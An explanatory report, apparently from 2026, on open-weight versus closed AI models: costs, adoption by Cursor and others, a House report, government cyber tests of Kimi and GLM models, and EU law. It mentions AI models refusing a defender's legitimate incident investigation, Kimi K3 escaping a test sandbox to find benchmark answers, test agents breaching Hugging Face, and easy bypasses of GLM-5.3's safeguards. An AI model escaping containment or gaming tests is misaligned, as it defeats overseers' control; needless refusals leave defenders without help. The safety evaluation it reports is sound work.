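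The company could also use fewer chips. K3's 1.56 terabytes of files would fit in the memory of 16 Nvidia H200 chips with some room left for conversations. At the same hourly price, those chips would cost $57,600 a month, the price of 77,000 tasks. But each chip would have less spare memory, so the system would handle fewer conversations at once and probably run more slowly.

Smaller models are cheaper to run but don't necessarily save money. At the earlier estimate of 35 milliseconds per token, Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studios would need nearly 12 minutes to write the 20,000 output tokens of the 40-step task, not counting the time to read the input. It could therefore finish at most 41 such tasks in an eight-hour day, and the same 41 tasks would cost $23 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Running a model on one's own hardware makes the most sense for companies with heavy, steady use, or with reasons other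 than price, such as keeping their code private.

### Are the closed labs losing money?

Price cuts don't reduce revenue if customers buy enough extra tokens. Woolf reports that Vercel, a web hosting company that also routes requests to AI models, found that the average cost per token on its service had fallen by October to 43.3% of its April level. Total spending still rose, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. The average also falls when customers move to cheaper models, so it isn't a direct measure of price cuts.

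Patience reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the second. Its adjusted operating margin, the share of revenue left after most costs, was 11%, or about $1.8 billion. This is evidence that cheap open-weight models have not yet made closed ones unprofitable. But revenue had grown about 147% in the previous quarter, and an adjusted margin leaves out some expenses. Anthropic's draft prospectus shows a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of the year, though this comes largely from how it accounts for its financing agreements and is weak evidence about the price of tokens.

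An operating margin also doesn't show how much Anthropic earns on each token, because the company pays for research and staff out of the same revenue. A lab can make a large profit on every request and still have little left after those expenses. If it had to match an open-weight host's prices, it could still profit on each request but might have to spend less on training its next model.

OpenAI's position is less clear. According to Patience, its annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than the widely reported $70 billion, but revenue alone doesn't show whether its price cuts were profitable. Kharazian expects the price war to reduce what both labs can earn from their models, and thinks optimistic investors are wrong to assume that better models will always cost more.

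Cloutier and colleagues describe a more serious worry for the labs, which is that open-weight models will stay close enough to the frontier to make models interchangeable. One host, Fireworks AI, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. OpenAI's volume has probably grown since then, and tokens from a cheap model bring in less money, so Fireworks was not necessarily the bigger business. Anthropic also depends heavily on two customers, which provided about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year. They have more to gain than most from negotiating a discount or moving some of their work to a cheaper model.

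The third-quarter figures came too early to show the full effect of the cuts. Anthropic lowered the price of cached input for Fable on September 1 and released Opus 5.5 eight days before the quarter ended. Its fourth-quarter results will be the first to include both cuts for a full quarter, along with competition from K3.1 Pro.

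## Who switches to open-weight coding models, and who stays with closed ones?

The clearest cases of switching to open-weight models so far are companies that build a model into a product or run the same kind of job thousands of times a day. Programmers who use an agent for varied, difficult work seem mostly to have stayed with closed models. Nobody has a full count, because companies can download a model without telling anyone, and each available figure covers only part of the market.

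### What the usage figures count

Routing services send customers' requests to many models, so they can compare the use of open and closed ones directly. *State of AI* (2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by the routing service OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that open-weight models' share of tokens had reached about a third by late 2025. But more than half of the open-weight tokens were used for role-playing, and Claude still handled most of the programming. The study came out before Kimi K2.5 and K3. It also leaves out programmers who subscribe to Claude Code or Codex, and companies that run models on their own chips.

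The economists Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that open models had only about 20% of the tokens on OpenRouter, although closed ones cost about six times as much on average. They estimated that customers worldwide would have saved about $25 billion a year if they had switched wherever an open model was cheaper and scored at least as well on benchmarks. This estimate probably overstates the possible savings, because two models with the same benchmark score may not be equally useful, and switching takes time and money. OpenAI has also cut the prices of its small models sharply since the study.

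Cloutier and colleagues provide more recent data from an inference provider, reporting that Fireworks AI processed 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That total doesn't show how much of the work was programming, and agents inflate it by resending the conversation at every step. The 40-step task described earlier uses 1.98 million tokens, only 108,000 of them new, so 40 trillion tokens would cover about 20 million such tasks. At K3's launch prices, those tasks would bring in $23 million a day, or about $2.1 billion a quarter, which is an eighth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Actual revenue may be lower, because many open-weight models cost far less than K3.

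Downloads are the weakest measure of adoption, because a download for a student's experiment counts the same as one for a product that serves millions of customers. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading model repository over the preceding year, according to a November 2026 report by the chairs of two US House committees, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

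### Cursor's Composer

Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, lets programmers choose among models from several developers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, and that their cheap flat-rate plans limit what it can charge. Having its own model makes Cursor less dependent on the two companies.

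Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer named Fynn found out within hours by passing Cursor's traffic through a debugging program, which showed the underlying model's name in plain text. Cursor then confirmed it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

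According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose K2.5 after comparing base models on programming knowledge, efficiency, and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It continued K2.5's pretraining, mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning in the same harness that customers use. Besides rewarding correct code, Cursor penalised habits that annoy users, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. It also penalised length. The length penalty rises quickly at first and then flattens, so an unnecessary step adds more to the penalty on an easy request than in a job with hundreds of steps.

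Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common versions of SWE-bench, and its description is 390 characters long. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench. Outsiders can't repeat the test, but the tasks show that Cursor could add knowledge of real engineering work to K2.5. Interconnects argues that closed labs have an advantage because they can learn from people using tools like Claude Code at work. Cursor has the same kind of information, and could use it to improve a strong model because K2.5's weights are open.

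Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Training Kimi took about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, and Cursor's own training took the rest. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share was 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. If the two figures count the same things, Cursor nearly doubled its own training between versions. These shares don't measure how much of Composer's ability comes from Kimi. Without K2.5, Cursor would have had to pretrain a trillion-parameter model first.

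When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it disclosed that the model was built on Kimi, and it made Composer 2.5 the default in its menu. Many programmers may therefore be using a model derived from a Chinese open-weight model without having chosen to. Composer's own weights are not public, so a survey of which models people use would probably count it as closed.

Open weights gave Cursor a cheap way to start making models, but it may not need Moonshot's for much longer. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August at an implied value of $60 billion, and Cursor says the two are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total computing. Cursor has also told the House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", though it has made no decision and set no timetable (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash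 run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

### Airbnb and DoorDash

The other two companies in the House report use Chinese models mainly for work other than programming. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

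DoorDash has put 25 Chinese model families into real use, which it defines as spending at least $5,000 on running each one. Its total spending on running them could therefore be as low as $125,000, so the number of models is a poor measure of how much DoorDash relies on them. DoorDash told the committees that it could take up to six months to replace one model that is built into a larger system, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

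### The House report

On November 20, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published a report comparing Chinese AI models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect Chinese models to be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

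The Composer 2 case supports the chairs' concern about tracing models. But DoorDash's answer suggests that removing a model is much easier than removing network equipment, at least for a company that knows where its models are. The chairs also worry more broadly about dependence on Chinese developers. These developers are winning customers at a loss, with state support, and have begun to ask large commercial users for separate agreements. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

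One of the report's 12 recommendations would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Another would create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Without that list, a contractor that writes government software with a tool like Cursor might unknowingly break the rule.

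The chairs also want a national effort to build American open-weight models. The investigation examined whether American companies must choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones (Select Committee on the CCP, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, giving those companies another option.

None of the recommendations is law. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the government banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems in October, and that the Trump administration is considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

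### The case for using them anyway

Chinese state media call the investigation political. In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts warn that such pressure will raise costs for American companies and consumers.

The stronger reply is that running a model on one's own machines sends nothing to its developer. OpenHands' *Open Models Are Closing the Coding Gap* points out that a company's code, prompts and records of its agents' work can stay on hardware it controls. OpenHands makes a harness that works with any model, so it benefits when customers switch, but the point is correct. A company worried about its source code would expose less of it by running Kimi itself than by sending its code to a closed American service.

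The committees accept part of this, saying that hosting a model on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash also said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. A downloaded model keeps working even if its developer changes the terms for later versions, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to its two best models overnight in June.

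Keeping data at home doesn't make a model's output trustworthy, however. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A coding agent also runs commands, so a harness with open network access could send data out even though the weights can't. Code review and a sandbox reduce both risks, and are worth using with American models too. Customers who use Moonshot's own service don't keep their data at home, because they send Moonshot their code.

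Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley (2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) that companies will ignore security to get lower upfront costs.

### Why many customers stay

For a programmer, a better answer can easily be worth more than cheaper tokens, because someone may spend a day undoing a bad design decision made by the cheaper model. On sudo L7, the earlier test of design choices and hidden risks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved three times as many tasks as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

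Speed matters too. OpenHands cites a July test in which K3 averaged 619 seconds per programming task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 182. If a programmer paid $60 an hour waited for each task to finish, the extra time on K3 would cost about $7 per task, several times the cost of the tokens in the 40-step example. The delay matters much less for jobs that run overnight, and another host might serve K3 faster.

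Another reason to stay with closed models is that closed labs design their models and harnesses together. Engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks tried Kimi K2 in Claude Code and concluded that, although the combination was cheaper, Claude Code wasn't the best tool for Kimi. K3 works much better in other companies' harnesses than K2 did, so this reason is getting weaker. Cursor trained its model inside its own harness, which *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes as the best of both worlds, but few customers could afford to do the same.

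Many programmers pay a flat monthly fee for Claude Code or Codex. An open-weight model's cheaper tokens save them nothing unless they cancel the subscription, and an employer that pays for the subscription may not let them use anything else.

A company that runs its own model also has to maintain the servers and plan for busy periods, and it has no supplier to call about unexpected model behaviour. A host can take over much of that work, but legal protection is harder to replace. The MIT licence provides software "as is", without a warranty, while Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. A company that builds a product on a Chinese model also faces the risk that the US government might later restrict that model.

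Changing models takes one setting in some harnesses, but a business with a working product has to test the product again, and may have to rewrite its prompts and repeat its security review. A small saving per task justifies this work only if the business runs very many tasks.

### Closed labs are still growing

Anthropic's revenue rose 45%, from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third. Growth was much faster in the second quarter, but Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, calls 45% remarkable at this scale and is wary of treating the slowdown as a crisis. The slowdown looks milder in dollars, since revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third.

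Moonshot's sales in June, by comparison, were running at about $75 million a quarter. That excludes what other hosts earned from its models, but open-weight developers are clearly not yet taking most of the new spending. Their models may still have slowed Anthropic's growth since July, when K3's weights came out. Price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic may have slowed it too. Anthropic can also keep growing while it loses some routine work to cheaper models, because its customers are finding new uses for agents faster than they are moving existing work elsewhere.

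### The work that moves first

High-volume, repetitive work, such as Airbnb's support summaries, moves to open-weight models first. One team can test a model on a sample, switch thousands of requests at once, and quickly recover the cost of switching. The closest equivalent in programming is routine fixes that existing tests can check. Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that open models would gain most in repetitive automation, while closed models would keep the users who constantly bring new problems.

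Composer is a partial exception to that prediction, because Cursor's users bring it new problems all day. But Cursor had its own harness and tasks, and enough money to do most of the training itself. Other coding products with those advantages could do the same, and their users would switch without having to do anything.

Companies that can't let their code leave their own systems are another group that switches early, although some never used closed models. Programmers with hard, varied work and a subscription that someone else pays for are likely to be the slowest to switch. Federal contractors would have to avoid Chinese models if the House proposal became law, but they could still use American ones such as Ergo or Muse Spark Open.

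## What do developers do about safety when the weights are public?

Developers of open-weight models have to do most of their safety work before they publish the weights, because afterwards they no longer control who runs the model or why. In 2026 Moonshot AI removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing. Both models are still good at hacking, and outside testers found that the models' refusals gave little protection. Both also help people who defend computer systems, and there is little public evidence so far of harm traceable to either model.

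Most of the testing concerns hacking because an agent that can trace a bug through a large project and check its own fix has many of the skills it needs to find and exploit a security flaw.

### What publication takes away

The developer of a closed model can add filters, watch for suspicious use, ban customers and switch the model off. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that all of these measures depend on controlling access. A company that hosts an open-weight model can also add filters, but users can avoid them by running the weights elsewhere.

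Refusals trained into a model remain when its weights are released, but users can remove them by modifying the model. If someone finds a weakness in the safeguards, the developer can publish a better version but can't replace the copies people already have. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

Publishing the weights also makes whoever runs the model responsible for containing it. In August, K3 escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). An organisation that runs K3 on its own machines has to notice such behaviour itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends deciding in advance who approves an agent's access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to TechInformed's summary of its advice.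 It also advises giving agents temporary credentials and no more access than they need.

### The government tests of Kimi K3

In July 2026, a week after K3 went on sale, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

One of their tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. The worst outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code.

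The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, ending with data theft. A human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

The table's American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

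| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attacks completed, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model in that area, but clearly worse than the American models. Distillation may be part of the reason, as The Decoder suggested.

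UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it and gives it a way in. K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The test network was also easier to attack than most real ones, since it had a deliberate route for the attacker, nobody defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes ran only some of their usual tests, for technical reasons related to how Moonshot hosted K3.

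K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models did better, but they ran with their filters off, so the table overstates their advantage over K3 for someone who wants to break into a network without permission.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports similar findings in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions because K3 kept track of its progress and recovered from failed approaches. But K3's search for new flaws did not lead to a confirmed way of doing damage.

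The institutes published their findings four days before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot kept to its schedule.

### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot did more with its next model, K3.1 Pro. During training, it noticed that the model was steadily getting better at exploiting security flaws. Maier explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

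Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released version with one trained on everything. Its test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the program and a short hint, and must achieve arbitrary code execution with the usual protections switched on. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

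The comparison is useful because few developers publish one like it, but the effect is small. K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the full training would have added. The removal is also only a minor obstacle to an attacker, who can keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores without and with the removal would mean success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt, and the average number of attempts per success would rise from 1.8 to 2.4.

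Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, so an attacker deterred by the cut could use that model instead. Moonshot's restraint mainly kept it from publishing the open-weight model with the highest score on this test. The restraint doesn't seem to have hurt K3.1 Pro much as a coding agent, since it came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot's launch figures.

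It is also unclear how hard it would be to train the missing skills back in. The best evidence that removing data can have a lasting effect comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studied models trained from the start without certain material on biological threats. The models still mostly lacked this knowledge after up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training designed to restore it, whereas ordinary refusal training is much easier to undo.

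That result may not carry over to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot built it on K3, whose weights were already public, so the company could remove material only from the later stages of training. Knowledge about biological threats also consists largely of facts that a developer can leave out, while hacking relies on the same understanding of code as programming. And 300 million tokens is not much for a well-funded group. Xiaomi used ten times as many in a single reinforcement learning update for MiMo-V2.6.

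### The absolute frontier

AsiaOne reports that Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by citing its principle of not publishing weights that would extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot says the model is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

Maier takes the argument seriously but objects that the comparison relies on an internal test, which outsiders can't repeat, and that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download.

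AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, answers part of the first objection. It reports tests of the two models on three new simulated networks with better defences than The Last Ones. Mythos 5 came out in June, so the result fits Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. When they had to break in from outside, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Neither model completed the hardest network, which had no known weaknesses, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run. With so few attempts, the differences between K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could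 easily be due to chance. The networks had no active defenders.

K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify or trick it. A successful attack cost about $42 in tokens. If failed attempts cost the same, the cost including failures was roughly $140 per success on the first network.

The harder objection is to the principle itself, which compares K3.1 Pro with the most that closed models can do, even though hardly anyone is allowed to use closed models at full capability. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved organisations and sells the same model with filters to everyone else as Fable. The release of K3.1 Pro greatly increased what an anonymous person can do without a filter, even though it did not advance what the best models can do. A principle aimed at misuse would have to compare an open-weight model with what the public can already get closed models to do.

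Moonshot could answer that this standard would rule out almost any good coding model, and that defenders need those too. It also argues that hacking ability should spread gradually, so that people have time to adapt. That time may be about 4 to 7 months, which is how far AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were behind the closed frontier at hacking. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5. On Epoch AI's separate hacking index, GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind.

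### Z.ai's two-week delay

On August 14, three weeks after the government tests of K3, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on its own service. The open-weight model was better at hacking than K3, and Z.ai said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, only selected security companies could test it, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

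*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model improved more at exploiting them than Z.ai intended. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 but below Mythos 5's 78.0%. On CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly higher than any closed model.

Publishing these scores gave defenders some warning. But a short delay helps only if testers can find problems and the developer can fix them in that time, and GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak when Z.ai had finished work on them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic,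 which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open-weight models are dangerous, but anyone with the weights can repeat their tests of GLM-5.3.

Developers often release weights before outside testing is finished. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about three weeks after the weights were due to be released. AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro nearly five weeks after the weights came out.

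| Model | What the developer did before publishing the weights | What outside testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Sold access for 11 days | Safeguards did not prevent attempts at hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | Published hacking scores; two weeks of tests with selected partners | Simple techniques bypassed the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Removed hacking material and published the effect; sold access for 12 days | No refusals in AISI's tests |

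DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but not consistently enough to impede the tests. Acceptable-use rules, like those in Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, may deter companies with lawyers but are unlikely to stop criminals.

Moonshot's principle is the only one of these measures that could, in theory, stop a release altogether, and only if one of its models overtook every closed model at hacking. The closed labs, by contrast, let only registered organisations use their most capable hacking models.

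### Security fixes that have not reached users

In October, Epoch AI showed what GLM-5.3 could do against widely used software. Mozilla publishes the source code of its Firefox browser, so security fixes appear there before users receive them in an update. Anyone who recognises such a fix can work out what flaw it repairs. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) notes that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements to make them less obvious.

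*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 recognised security fixes in Firefox. The researchers gave it basic tools, a version of Firefox and the information public on that version's release day, then left it to work alone. For all six versions current between September 17 and October 26, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

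The model needed 12 to 48 hours per version, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Each time, it also rediscovered a flaw that was not yet public. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its October 27 release. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. A better model might succeed, but the failure shows that how a company builds and updates its software still matters a lot.

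Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview produced 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. But Anthropic gave that model only to selected organisations, whereas anyone can download Z.ai's weights. The easiest remedy may be for software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

### What European law requires

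The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the developer is based. These developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act excuses open-source developers from most of the other paperwork, unless their model poses what it calls systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, a licence doesn't count as open source if it makes large companies seek a separate agreement. Under this reading, GLM's usual MIT licence would qualify, but the licences of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would not.

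The EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer then has to notify the Commission, test whether the model can be misused, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties still apply when the developer publishes the weights, though protecting them from theft has little purpose once anyone can download them.

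By the earlier estimate, pretraining K3 took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold, and pretraining MiMo-V2.6-Pro took 7.6 × 10²⁴, just under it. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active weights, so by the same rule of thumb it would cross the threshold only after about 42 trillion tokens of training. A model could therefore be better at hacking than K3 and still fall below the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which would be the natural solution if GLM-5.3 turned out to be below it.

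The duties can pass to a company that modifies a model. Under the guidelines, this generally happens when the company's own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Cursor used about three times as much compute for Composer 2 as Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5, so it would be well above that threshold. Most fine-tuning uses far less, and removing a model's refusals would almost never require a third.

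Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act and to ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall works for a closed service. With an open-weight model like K3, the Commission could stop European companies from hosting it but could not recover copies that people had already downloaded. The Act has more influence before publication, when a developer that wants European customers has a reason to test the model and record the results.

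### The case for openness

Defenders often need a model that will analyse an attack. After OpenAI's test agents escaped from their environment and breached Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face asked leading American models to help investigate. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Requests from attackers and defenders can be hard for a filter to tell apart because they contain much the same text. Closed labs can make exceptions for approved organisations, but a small company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply.

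Open weights also let an organisation examine its software for flaws without showing the code to anyone. This matters for banks, hospitals and governments with old programs full of flaws and no budget for a security review, an argument Moonshot makes for K3.1 Pro. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws for selected partners, so this work doesn't require open weights. But those partners are a small share of the people who have software to protect.

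AISI warns about the risks of open models, but it also says its Model Transparency team depends on weights for some of its safety research. Someone who can see a model's internal calculations can look for hidden behaviour that its answers don't reveal. A closed lab can study its own models this way, but the public has to trust the lab's account. Because GLM-5.3's weights are published, a competitor and a research group both examined the model without needing Z.ai's permission.

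Computer security also has a long tradition of assuming that attackers will find flaws anyway, so publishing them helps defenders more. Epoch AI's study partly supports this. The group found a previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla repaired, because it could run GLM-5.3 itself.

The same study shows the limits of the tradition. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a fix helps only the users who install it, and GLM-5.3 exploited flaws before users had installed fixes. Equipment in factories and hospitals can go years without an update. Outside inspection also comes too late to prevent a release, at least while developers allow only two weeks for it.

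Developers can weigh the benefits and risks of openness separately for each model. The case for publishing is strong for most coding agents, because they are no better at hacking than models people already have. It is weaker for a model that is much better at hacking than anything the public can use without a filter. Giving vetted defenders a longer period with such a model would preserve many of the benefits of openness, because they could find and fix flaws before everyone else got the weights.

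### How much harm has come from open models?

Criminals are interested in open-weight models. In June, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026) that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Forescout, a security company, found no convincing candidates among the models that criminals advertise to each other, and its investigation of their forums suggested that they were more interested in mainstream models. Neither finding shows that an open-weight model has enabled a successful attack.

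The closest thing to an attack traced to an open-weight model is an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Researchers at the company Dream found that it used open-source AI agents, according to Axios. This doesn't establish that the underlying model was open-weight, because an open-source agent may be only the harness, the software around a model, which can send its requests to a closed model.

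OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted in August that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking ability would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with the developers of those models, and its own models were involved in the breach of Hugging Face, one of the best-documented incidents of the summer.

But a lack of traced cases is weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones. When a customer misuses Claude, Anthropic has a record of the conversation, and in September it published examples of such misuse. Nobody keeps a similar record when a criminal runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips. Investigators would have to infer the model from what the attack left behind, and different models often write very similar code. Closed models will therefore appear in more reports even if attackers use both equally.

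Better evidence could come from servers that police or security companies seize from attackers, since these may still hold the harness, its logs and the model's files. A count of the models found there would reveal more about real harm than any benchmark, but it would probably arrive months after the attacks.

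## How does this competition affect safety practices at closed labs?

Competition has changed what closed labs promise about safety. Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause in February 2026 and gave competition as one reason, and OpenAI's rules let it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them. There is much less evidence that competition has weakened the safeguards on the models people use, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in summer 2026. Most of the pressure seems to come from other closed labs, but open-weight models also add pressure because customers can run them without filters.

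### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the argument that competition harms safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins.

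The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters in deciding the race, and when it is small, a team can win by cutting safety precautions.

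Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both start at s = 0.9, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, or 0.9, so the gain is 0.009. The cost is an extra 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, or 0.005. The cut pays, and the other team has the same reason to make it. They stop only when the gain equals the cost:

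s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

In this case s is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Both teams would have been better off staying completely safe, because each would then have had an even chance of winning with an AI that works, worth 0.5. After all the cuts to safety, each team's position is worth 0.25.

The next table uses the paper's formulas, with µ still at 1, to show how the chance of disaster changes.

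| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
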